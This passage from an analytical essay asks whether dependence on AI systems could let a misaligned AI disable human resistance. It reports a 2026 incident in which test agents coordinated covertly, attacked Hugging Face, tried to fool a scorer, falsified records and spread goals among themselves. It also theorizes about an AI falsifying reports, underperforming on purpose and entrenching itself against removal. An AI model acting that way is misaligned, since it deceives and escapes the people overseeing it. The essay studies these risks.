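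The losses were small probably mainly because customers had had Fable 5 for only three days. The research firm Gartner thought that this limited the immediate impact (*Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*). Anthropic's other models also kept working, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before.

A few customers may have come to depend on Fable 5 without choosing to. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned about business software that automatically switches to the newest model. Such software could have moved a company's sales system to Fable 5 on Tuesday, and the company would have lost access to the model on Friday. The company might not have been free to switch to another model at once. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check first whether their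 contracts, testing procedures or industry rules required a review.

Gartner advised customers to decide for themselves which tasks a weaker model could take over, instead of accepting Anthropic's automatic choice, and to pause the rest. Where a process depended entirely on the newest model's abilities, the work might have to go back to people.

This problem probably gets worse as the best model's lead over the others grows. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from other companies, and said they could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, substitutes for that task were already on the market. Anthropic also claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, which would have left a security team that wanted it for that work with no equally good substitute.

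Buying from a second supplier would also have helped less than usual. In the same month, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of approved customers at the US government's request, so one government was restricting the newest models of two competitors at once. AI users can share a dependence on one authority, as well as on the same weights, data, providers, clouds or chips. The older models of both companies stayed available, so this was far from a common-mode failure of American AI.

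When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to the older Opus 4.8, so substitution continued in part after the suspension ended. Some users complained that the restored model was worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

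The suspension is better evidence about conditions 1 and 2 than about premise 3. It confirmed that many users can depend on a common point and that someone outside the company can reach it with a single letter. A fair test of premise 3 would need a model that customers had relied on for years, with no older version to return to.

### Claude at the Pentagon, 2026

The Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, comes closer to such a test. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security reviews for classified work. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud until early 2026. Military staff therefore had more than a year to build their work around one company's models.

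Most of that work seems to have been advisory. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Claude could still influence what the weapons hit, because Palantir's Maven system passed images and other data to Claude and other models, which helped analysts identify potential targets. *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, the Polish broadcaster TVN24's summary of BBC reporting, describes this.

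The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In mid-February, a defense official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were behind in specialized government uses, Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products.

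#### Changing the model and changing the work

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple, and the magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that the swap itself takes minutes. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks, which made a possible replacement available.

Changing everything built around the model took longer. Staff had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately, and the new models had to pass security reviews. Users also had to learn what mistakes the new models tended to make. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to check twice. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones, so the replacement might at first be more dangerous than either model would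 be with users experienced in it.

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude varied widely. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, thought certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

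Private companies could begin replacing Claude sooner. The investment firm J2 Ventures said that ten of its companies with Pentagon work had stopped using Claude for defense purposes within days and were looking for another service, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These startups presumably had fewer old systems to rewire and fewer approvals to wait for.

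Meanwhile, some of the work went back to people. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) cites an official who told Reuters that staff were using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task they had previously given to Claude. Programmers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir also had to do some rebuilding, because many of Maven's workflows had been written with Claude Code.

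This fallback was presumably slower, and nobody seems to have measured by how much.

#### The exemptions and the missed deadline

The Pentagon soon allowed exceptions. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo that let units keep Claude beyond six months in "rare and extraordinary circumstances," according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*. A unit had to show that the work was critical to its mission and directly supported national security operations, and that no viable alternative existed. It also had to submit a plan for limiting the risks.

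Davies's test is close to the definition of critical dependence. A list of how many exemptions the Pentagon granted, and for what, would be the best evidence on premise 3 in defense, but no such list appears to be public. The memo gave priority to removing Anthropic's products from systems related to nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense.

The Pentagon also required its contractors to certify within 180 days that they had stopped using Anthropic's products. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, thought most of them would struggle to prove it, because code from Anthropic might be hidden in software they had bought. An organization that wants to know how much it depends on an AI faces the same difficulty.

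The six months ran out in late August. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

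The BBC's sources gave a different account of Maven. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, Prensa Libre's Spanish version of the BBC report, appeared just after the October announcement. In it, several people familiar with the matter said that the Pentagon had been using Claude until the week before, including for operations against Iran, and that Claude was still part of Maven. Michael had a reason to make the migration look smooth, and the BBC's mostly anonymous sources may not have known about every unit. It is possible that the main functions had moved while some teams kept old workflows, but that is hard to reconcile with "all" and "months ago".

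The removal took more than seven months, over a month past its deadline, which is a long time for a tool that mostly gave advice. Kahn took this as evidence that integrated AI tools cannot simply be plugged in and swapped.

Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. Some military users delayed switching because they thought Claude was better than its rivals, and others because they expected the two sides to settle. Court rulings were also mixed. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic against the broader government restrictions, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation. The department was also fighting a war. With more pressure and fewer reviews, it could probably have replaced Claude in less than seven months.

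The case also doesn't show how much damage a sudden loss would do, because Claude kept running while the Pentagon used its six months' notice to look for replacements. An attacker would give no warning. If Claude had stopped on 27 February, analysts would have entered the war with Iran the next day with Excel and whatever they remembered of their old methods. They might have coped, since the armed forces had planned campaigns without language models until about two years earlier.

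#### Several suppliers, one platform

Michael later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any one company might fall behind. The Pentagon now buys from several developers. Michael claimed that soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Some of this praise may be promotional, since a contractor had complained in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

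Having several models on the same network should shorten *R* considerably the next time a supplier withdraws, because the reviews would already be finished and some users would already know the alternatives. Having several models would help less against errors that capable models share. Maven is also still one platform from one company, so a fault in Palantir's software could cut off analysts from every model inside it.

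### The cases side by side

| Case | Who relied on the system | What stopped | Time to repair or replace | Main limit as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Large organizations with Falcon on Windows | About 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the update; about a week to restart most machines | The cure was simple and known within hours |
| AWS, October 2025 | Customers of the Virginia data centers, and some elsewhere | Apps, payments, some banks' online services | Under 3 hours for the first fault; about 15 for most services | Most customers waited and did not substitute |
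| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The public and businesses; selected security teams | Two models, while Anthropic's others kept running | 14 days for Mythos 5 at about 100 US organizations; 19 days for Fable 5 | Customers had used the models for only three days |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Analysts, planners and programmers | Nothing at once; staff moved in stages | More than seven months, with a six-month deadline | Claude kept working during the search for replacements |

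### How close any of this came to critical dependence

In all four cases, people got the function back or found a substitute, and no loss came close to leaving a society unable to organize itself. That counts against the strongest form of premise 3, in which relying on a shared system quickly leaves its users helpless. But the Pentagon case supports a weaker form, in which *R* can grow to months even when rival products are for sale. An organization has to replace the procedures, approvals and habits it built around the old model, which can be harder than replacing the model itself.

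*R* also depended on something outside the failed system still working. Technicians had computers without Falcon, Fable 5's customers had older models, and the Pentagon had OpenAI. If these had failed at the same time, *R* would have been the time needed to do the work by hand. Premise 3 is therefore much more dangerous in combination with premise 2.

These cases barely test whether people could still do the work by hand. The Pentagon had used Claude on classified networks for less than two years, too short a time for most analysts to retire or forget their training.

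The amount of work people can do by hand matters as much as whether they know how. One official told Vincent that Claude, on a computer at home, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That is a twelvefold difference, though it is one person's impression of office work. If an agency cut its staff to match the faster tool and then lost it, the agency would produce about a twelfth of its former output, even if every remaining employee knew the old method. Hiring and training the other eleven-twelfths of the workforce would take much longer than minutes.

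## What could a misaligned AI do from inside the systems people depend on?

The center-of-gravity argument differs from paralysis theory in that the hub would be the attacker rather than the target. Warden's aircraft had to get past a country's air defenses before they could bomb its power stations. An AI that already ran the power stations would not have to get past any defenses, because the utility would have installed it, connected it to the controls and given it the passwords.

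Premise 4 is that a misaligned AI controls the systems people depend on or can disable them. Being inside those systems mostly meets condition 2, that the attacker can reach the common point. But unless an instance finds a way around its permissions, it can do only what they allow, so an AI that drafts a bank's letters could not stop the bank's payments.

### Stopping, falsifying and staying

The crudest thing a misaligned AI could do is stop working. The damage would reach every function that relied on it (condition 1), but it would paralyze people only if it spread faster than it could be repaired (condition 3) and no fallback existed (condition 4). An AI that kept the records of gas stocks and food deliveries could also use them to stop when a country's reserves were lowest.

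But stopping would immediately reveal that the AI was misaligned. If people recovered, they would remove it, and it would be unlikely to get a second chance.

A misaligned AI could also keep a service running but falsify what people see. Suppose an army's fuel system reports that an empty depot is full. Officers send a column there, and nobody looks for a fault because nothing seems wrong. This affects condition 3, since repair cannot begin until somebody knows that something is broken. It also gets around condition 4. Quartermasters who can still run the depots by telephone would have no reason to do so while the screens look normal, so the AI could defeat a fallback that had not decayed. The AI would not need much authority either, because one that only gives advice can still mislead the person who signs the order.

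An AI that supplied the observations in Boyd's cycle could cause the confusion he wanted by changing its reports. But people eventually discover that reports are false, as when a military column arrives and finds no fuel. If two banks each record a payment between them, a false entry at one would conflict with the entry at the other, unless the same AI kept both records. Falsehoods would probably last longest where people rarely check them against the world, as with forecasts, risk scores and summaries of documents that nobody else has read. If the AI deliberately did its work slightly worse, that would be even harder to detect, because late deliveries and missed maintenance checks usually have innocent causes.

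Without using force, the AI could also make itself harder to remove. It could recommend closing the old system to save money, write code that only it could easily maintain, and take on small extra jobs until nobody had a complete list of them. Each step would look like good service while either adding to the functions that depend on the AI (condition 1) or removing a fallback (condition 4). An openly hostile AI could use threats instead. Karnofsky suggests in his Cold Takes post that AIs with enough weapons and human allies could make people hesitate to attack them, as people hesitate to attack many small countries today.

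An AI could do all of this without hating people. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that continued operation can be useful to a system whatever its final goal is, though they add that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist being stopped. Ordinary business also makes AI systems hard to remove. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to remove Claude, and nothing suggests that Claude resisted. An observer would therefore have trouble telling whether a system was hard to remove because it was misaligned and entrenching itself or because it was popular.

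### Would many instances act as one?

If a bank, an army and a port all used the same model, they would be running many separate instances of it, each with its own task and data. If one instance stopped the cranes at one port, it would cause a local accident. Premise 4 therefore holds only if many instances act together.

The argument that instances of the same AI would coordinate starts from their shared weights, which presumably give them the same aims and habits of reasoning. An instance could guess what the others would do by working out what it would do in their place, so they might coordinate with very little communication. Unlike human conspirators, instances that all wanted the same outcome would not have to worry that one of them would defect for a reward, because no reward could give it an outcome it preferred.

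But instances with identical weights can want different outcomes. Suppose training left every instance wanting as many ships as possible to use its own port. The instances in Rotterdam and Antwerp would then compete for ships, even though they are exact copies. If training had instead left them wanting ships everywhere to unload quickly, they would help each other. Philosophers call the first kind of aim indexical, because what it refers to depends on who holds it. Nobody knows which kind of aim today's training tends to produce, if it produces lasting aims at all.

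The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made the fullest case against the idea that misaligned AIs would unite. He accepts for the sake of argument that some AIs will have values unlike ours and will hide this while they are weak, but he doubts that they would then strike as a unified group. He notes that wealth among people, revenue among firms and power among nations are very unequal, yet one party rarely holds more than about 80 percent. He expects several developers to train competing AIs and customers to adapt them, so that even AIs from the same training run would differ. He also mentions that copies might not side with one another if their aims are indexical, meaning that each copy wants things for itself.

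Barnett thinks even an AI that could win a war against humanity would usually do better by trading with people and obeying the law. War destroys things the winner could have used, and the attacker might lose. If people are easy to beat, they are not much of a threat, so the AI gains little by beating them. He put the chance of a violent takeover in the next fifty years at maybe 10 percent.

This argument is strongest against open war, and the center-of-gravity argument weakens it. Paralysis is supposed to let an attacker win with few losses, so the more people depended on a few AI systems, the less a misaligned AI would lose by attacking. It would still lose something, since stopping the world's payments and freight would wreck a lot of what it might have traded for. Critics have also replied that a misaligned AI might be in a hurry. If developers were about to replace it, or were learning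 to build AIs that share human aims, its advantage would be temporary, and a bargain whose benefits took decades to arrive would be worth little to it. Barnett answered that this assumes the misaligned AIs would form one side. He expects shifting alliances that include people, and he would give AIs legal rights so that they have fewer grievances in common.

He also expects AIs to gradually get better at coordinating, so people would notice the harm while it was small and could pull back. His critics pointed to climate change, which people noticed decades ago and have found very hard to stop. In the summer of 2026, an accident at OpenAI tested some of these claims.

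### The swarm of July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret text called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, each supposed to work alone and without the internet. But the agents could install software from a shared internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there.

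Two reports from 26 August describe what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own account.

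The message board that most of the agents used began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. In the attack, agents ran their own commands on its servers and copied some private data. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent joined in.

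The agents organized themselves quickly. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to keep out of each other's way. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Agents often understood messages that looked too short to make sense. METR suggests this may be because they were instances of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

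Each agent had its own test to pass, so its aim would seem to concern only itself, yet METR did not see agents free-riding on the work of others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results because the information would help the rest. Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they were giving up less than it appears. Even so, the episode is evidence against Barnett's doubt that copies would side with one another.

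OpenAI says that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents got in the way of each other's work, and some ignored requests to pause. METR describes one agent that announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

The incident is little evidence of whether AIs from rival developers would work together. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. METR notes reports of other companies' agents improvising similar message boards, but those reports don't describe agents from different companies working together.

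The evidence on Barnett's expectation of early warning is mixed. The first known message between agents dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant and let the tests resume. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the attack, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The signs came gradually, as Barnett predicted, but OpenAI pulled back only after the damage.

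### What the agents were after

According to early reports, including one from Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. METR's researchers read the agents' written reasoning and concluded instead that the agents wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

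Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30 for solutions or other agents' records. An AI sorted the agents into these groups, and the researchers had no time to check its work carefully.

These agents were misaligned for a few days, but to attack a center of gravity, an AI would have to behave well for months or years while people came to depend on it, and then strike. These agents pursued a goal that came from their assignment, acted on it almost at once, and made little effort to hide from people. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

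OpenAI blames several features of the test and the training. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training had sometimes rewarded complicated cheating. OpenAI had also run the test without many of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. It reports that when it later gave a model ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to break into infrastructure during this one test fell by a factor of more than 100.

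Agents also took on goals from each other, which is harder to dismiss as a quirk of the test. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. OpenAI describes an agent that recognized an attack on Hugging Face as unauthorized and paused. It carried on after another agent wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline. If goals can spread by message, a few misaligned instances might be able to steer many others whose training gave them no harmful aims. Premise 4 would then not require every instance to be misaligned from the start.

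A single honest instance could also expose a plot by telling someone. METR searched about 1,300 records and found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a person in their reasoning, and none of them alerted anyone.

### Traces of the inside position

On 4 July, before the main board existed, the agents accidentally knocked out the software store by using it heavily. The outage prompted a security investigation, which fits the idea that stopping a service exposes an attacker. When OpenAI rebuilt the store, it also erased an earlier message board, but agents were leaving messages again within about a day of the tests restarting. They do not seem to have been defending anything, because the agent that started the main board did not know about the others. Erasing the messages had not removed the cause, and new instances of the same model had found the same opening.

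The agents also falsified records. In about 7 percent of the records METR examined, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it ran another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents meant to fool the scorer, but the records they altered were the same ones the investigators later read.

The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to do most of the reading. These instances often took the side of the agents they were reading about. One reported that an agent had sent Hugging Face malicious code with a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied, but could not rule it out.

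Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the most important place for a misaligned AI to be is inside the company that makes it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes how agents could set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, weaken the monitoring, and draw in each new model as it appeared. The company would meanwhile hand them more and more of its work, and governments and armies might come to depend on the models it sold, which would make the company the hub that all the other hubs depend on.

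Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is an impression that can't be checked against any scale. She expects agents to be capable of such a hidden operation within about six months, but says the agents in July were not trying very hard to be sneaky. The July incident is much weaker evidence about whether more capable agents would try to hide for a long time than about whether they could.

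### When people would switch it off

People who suspected an AI could switch it off, but a simple model shows why dependence makes that harder. Let *p* be the chance that leaving the AI on leads to a catastrophe, *L* the loss if that happens, and *C* the cost of doing without the AI. Leaving it on has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Switching it off costs *C* for certain. People should therefore switch it off when

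*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose *L* is 100. If people could easily do without the AI, *C* might be 1, and they should shut it down once *p* passes 1 percent. If finance and freight relied on it and the fallbacks were gone, *C* might be 30, and people should wait until *p* passed 30 percent. The AI would be equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second, people would be right to leave it running despite much stronger evidence against it.

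The difference matters because people get evidence gradually. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5 percent, and each warning sign is ten times as likely if the AI is dangerous as if it is safe. One sign raises *p* to about 5 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to about 33 percent. The first sign is enough when *C* is 1, but people need both when *C* is 30. In that second case, an AI that could falsify what people see would have to hide only one sign.

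The model makes several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- People can measure *L* and *C* in the same units. If *L* is the permanent loss of humanity's future, it may be thousands of times any *C*. With *L* at 10,000 and *C* at 30, people should act at 0.3 percent.
- Whoever decides bears the whole loss. A company that counted only a tenth of *L* as its own problem would wait until *p* was ten times as high.
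- Switching off works. If a chance *q* of catastrophe remains afterward, perhaps because copies are running elsewhere, people should act only when *p* exceeds *C*/*L* + *q*. With *C* at 30 and *q* at 10 percent, that means 40 percent.
- The choice is all or nothing. In practice, people could switch off one function at a time, or build a fallback first and so lower *C*.

Sienicki and Sienicki list three obstacles to a simple off switch that fit this model well. A system may be spread over many machines, which raises *q*. People may depend on it, which raises *C*. They may also fail to detect the problem, which keeps their estimate of *p* too low.

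The assumption about *L* is the most important one. If *L* is large enough, the rational threshold stays tiny even for a very dependent society, so the model alone cannot show that people would be right to hesitate. They might hesitate anyway, because the blackout would be immediate and voters would blame whoever ordered it, while experts would still be disputing the catastrophe.

### OpenAI's pauses

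OpenAI has stopped some of its systems since July. It restricted access to the research model behind the attack so tightly that METR could not test it. It also paused a type of training for models it planned to release. In late August, OpenAI said its largest planned training run was still on hold, a significant setback for its research.

OpenAI went further in September 2026. The Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use, which it defined broadly. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*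 (September 2026), connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

Tools let a model send a command, change a file or visit a website. Without them it can only produce text, so it could still mislead people but could not directly stop a service or copy itself anywhere. Pausing tools therefore prevents much of what an AI could do from the inside, with less disruption than switching the model off completely.

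The decision is good evidence that people could still stop some of the most capable models in September 2026, and that a company would do so over an incident with no reported serious damage. In the model's terms, OpenAI acted on a fairly low *p* because *C* was mostly a delay to its own research. News reports described the decision as a pause in training, so it is unclear how much, if anything, customers lost. *C* would be much larger for a model that clears a country's payments.

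OpenAI's new alarm procedure also depends on pauses doing little harm. When a monitor raises the most severe kind of alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A laboratory can accept that rule because a false alarm loses it a few hours of computing. If a grid operator had no way to run the grid without its AI, each pause would black out a city.

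## Would people be disabled if those systems stopped?

Premise 5 is that stopping the systems people depend on would disable human resistance. For that to happen, people would have to stay unable to organize until the AI had made itself safe from them, which might take days or years. A blackout or a frozen payment system would not be enough. Two cyberattacks from the 2010s show what people do when a system they rely on suddenly stops.

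### People improvise

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by hitting three regional power companies within half an hour. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training company SANS and the North American power industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC, reconstructs the attack. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks more than six months earlier through emails with infected Word and Excel files. They stole passwords, reached the control systems and learned to use them. Then they used the operators' own software to open breakers at 27 or more substations.

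The attackers also made repair harder. They wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even from a working computer. They set the backup power for at least one company's buildings to fail, and they flooded a call center with thousands of calls so that customers could not get through.

Power still returned within one to six hours. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, but repairing the computer systems took months. Two months after the attack, the companies were still operating under constraints, according to an official alert on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

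In June 2017, NotPetya, a malicious program that spread from Ukraine, destroyed the data on most of the computers at Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He said this would normally take at least six months, CIO Dive reported.

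While Maersk's systems were down, a ship carrying 10,000 to 20,000 containers arrived at a port somewhere every 15 minutes. Staff handled about 80 percent of the usual volume by hand, and the attack cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million, according to SecurityWeek. The 80 percent figure comes from the company's chairman, who was telling a story about his staff's heroism, and it averages over large differences, since some terminals closed for days.

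### What the improvisers still had

Both recoveries relied on people who knew the manual work and on equipment that allowed it. Ukrainian technicians could work the breakers by hand, and Maersk's staff knew what a booking should contain. If either company had run on AI for twenty years, it might not have had such people or equipment.

They also relied on things the attackers had missed. Maersk had about 150 servers that held the directory of its users and computers, each with a copy of the others' data. NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once, a common-mode failure that the copies could not prevent. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that one server in Ghana survived because a local power cut had taken it offline. Staff also kept in touch through WhatsApp on their own phones. An attack that included the phone networks would have made those ten days much harder.

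The size of the attack also matters, because crews can restart only so many substations in a day. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low, since few of the country's customers lost power, and only briefly. If a power company had ten crews that could each restart four substations a day, they would restore 27 substations within a day. Restoring 2,700 would take them 68 days, and they would have to keep finding fuel for their trucks.

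People's improvisation during local failures is good evidence that they can cope when the rest of society still works. It is weaker evidence that they could cope if an AI stopped electricity, telephones and fuel deliveries together, because people use each one to repair the others.

### How fast do people lose the skill?

The best-known field study, published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, looked at 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Their hospitals had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Across 1,443 examinations done without the AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of those done before its introduction and 22.4 percent of those done after.

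In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats this result as a signal that needs testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, raises more specific objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Other measures, such as the number of adenomas per examination, did not fall significantly.

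A Norwegian trial then found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2 percent afterward. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the AI. After it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, adjusted for differences between patients.

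Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. But if we take both studies at face value, they are compatible. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI for some patients while examining others without it in the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

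The timing in Budzyń's study is more relevant to paralysis, because an attack would catch people while they were relying on AI. Even temporary rustiness could do damage in the first days, but a fall of about a fifth in detection is far from being unable to do the job.

Experiments outside medicine also find short-term effects. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomized trials with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants solved 11 fraction problems with or without a chatbot. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The chatbot group solved 71 percent of these and the other group solved 77 percent. Chatbot users who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. In an earlier trial, where skipping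 carried no penalty, people who lost the chatbot also skipped more problems. In the larger trial, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

Those sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the trials are weak evidence about the effects of years of use. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews these and similar experiments and concludes that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. Older tools also give reason for doubt. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills.

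There are two reasons to take the problem more seriously than these small effects suggest. The first comes from research on pilots. A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, described in the same review, found that cockpit automation left pilots' manual control largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those are the skills people would need most after an attack, when they would have to work out for themselves what had gone wrong.

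The other reason is that organizations may not notice how much people depend on the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without it. Those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute afterward, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which would explain part of the gap. But people did better with the AI than alone, so a manager who saw only the assisted work would overestimate how well they could do without it.

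None of these studies covers the case that would worry a grid operator most, in which new staff never learn the manual work and the people who knew it retire. The skill would then be lost with hardly any forgetting, and staff would have to learn it from scratch. As of 2026, the evidence from lost skill is therefore suggestive at best for premise 5, though it would be much stronger for a workforce trained entirely with AI.

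### Places that use little AI

The power companies in Ukraine were attractive targets because they had automated so much. According to SANS and E-ISAC, the attackers could open many breakers remotely only because the companies had connected them to central control. A company that still sent workers to the substation to operate its breakers would have been safe from that part of the attack.

The same should hold for whole countries, which Jedlička expects to adopt AI at different speeds. If AI ran the ports of Rotterdam and Shanghai but not those of poorer countries, an attack would leave a large part of humanity with working ports, payments and governments. Religious communities that avoid computers, and organizations that distrust them, would also be able to act.

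But people who could still act might not be able to stop the AI. Most of the largest data centers are in the United States and China, which are also among the countries most likely to depend on AI in their armies and infrastructure. A country whose own systems all worked might lack the aircraft, satellites or intelligence to find and reach the AI's servers.

Poor, lightly armed guerrillas can outlast an advanced state's army, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan, but they win mostly by making occupation too expensive. An AI might not want to occupy anything. If it needed only some data centers, power stations and factories, it could leave the mountains of Afghanistan alone indefinitely, and the people there would be free without threatening it.

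This reply assumes that only armies could threaten the AI. But people live near a data center in Virginia, and its transmission lines run through open country. Many of those people would depend heavily on AI at work, but they would not need it to switch off a transformer. Uneven dependence therefore helps most if it exists inside the advanced countries, for example in a utility that kept its manual controls or an army unit that still trained with paper maps. If only remote regions could manage without AI, humanity would probably survive, but it probably could not resist the AI.

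### Networks with hubs

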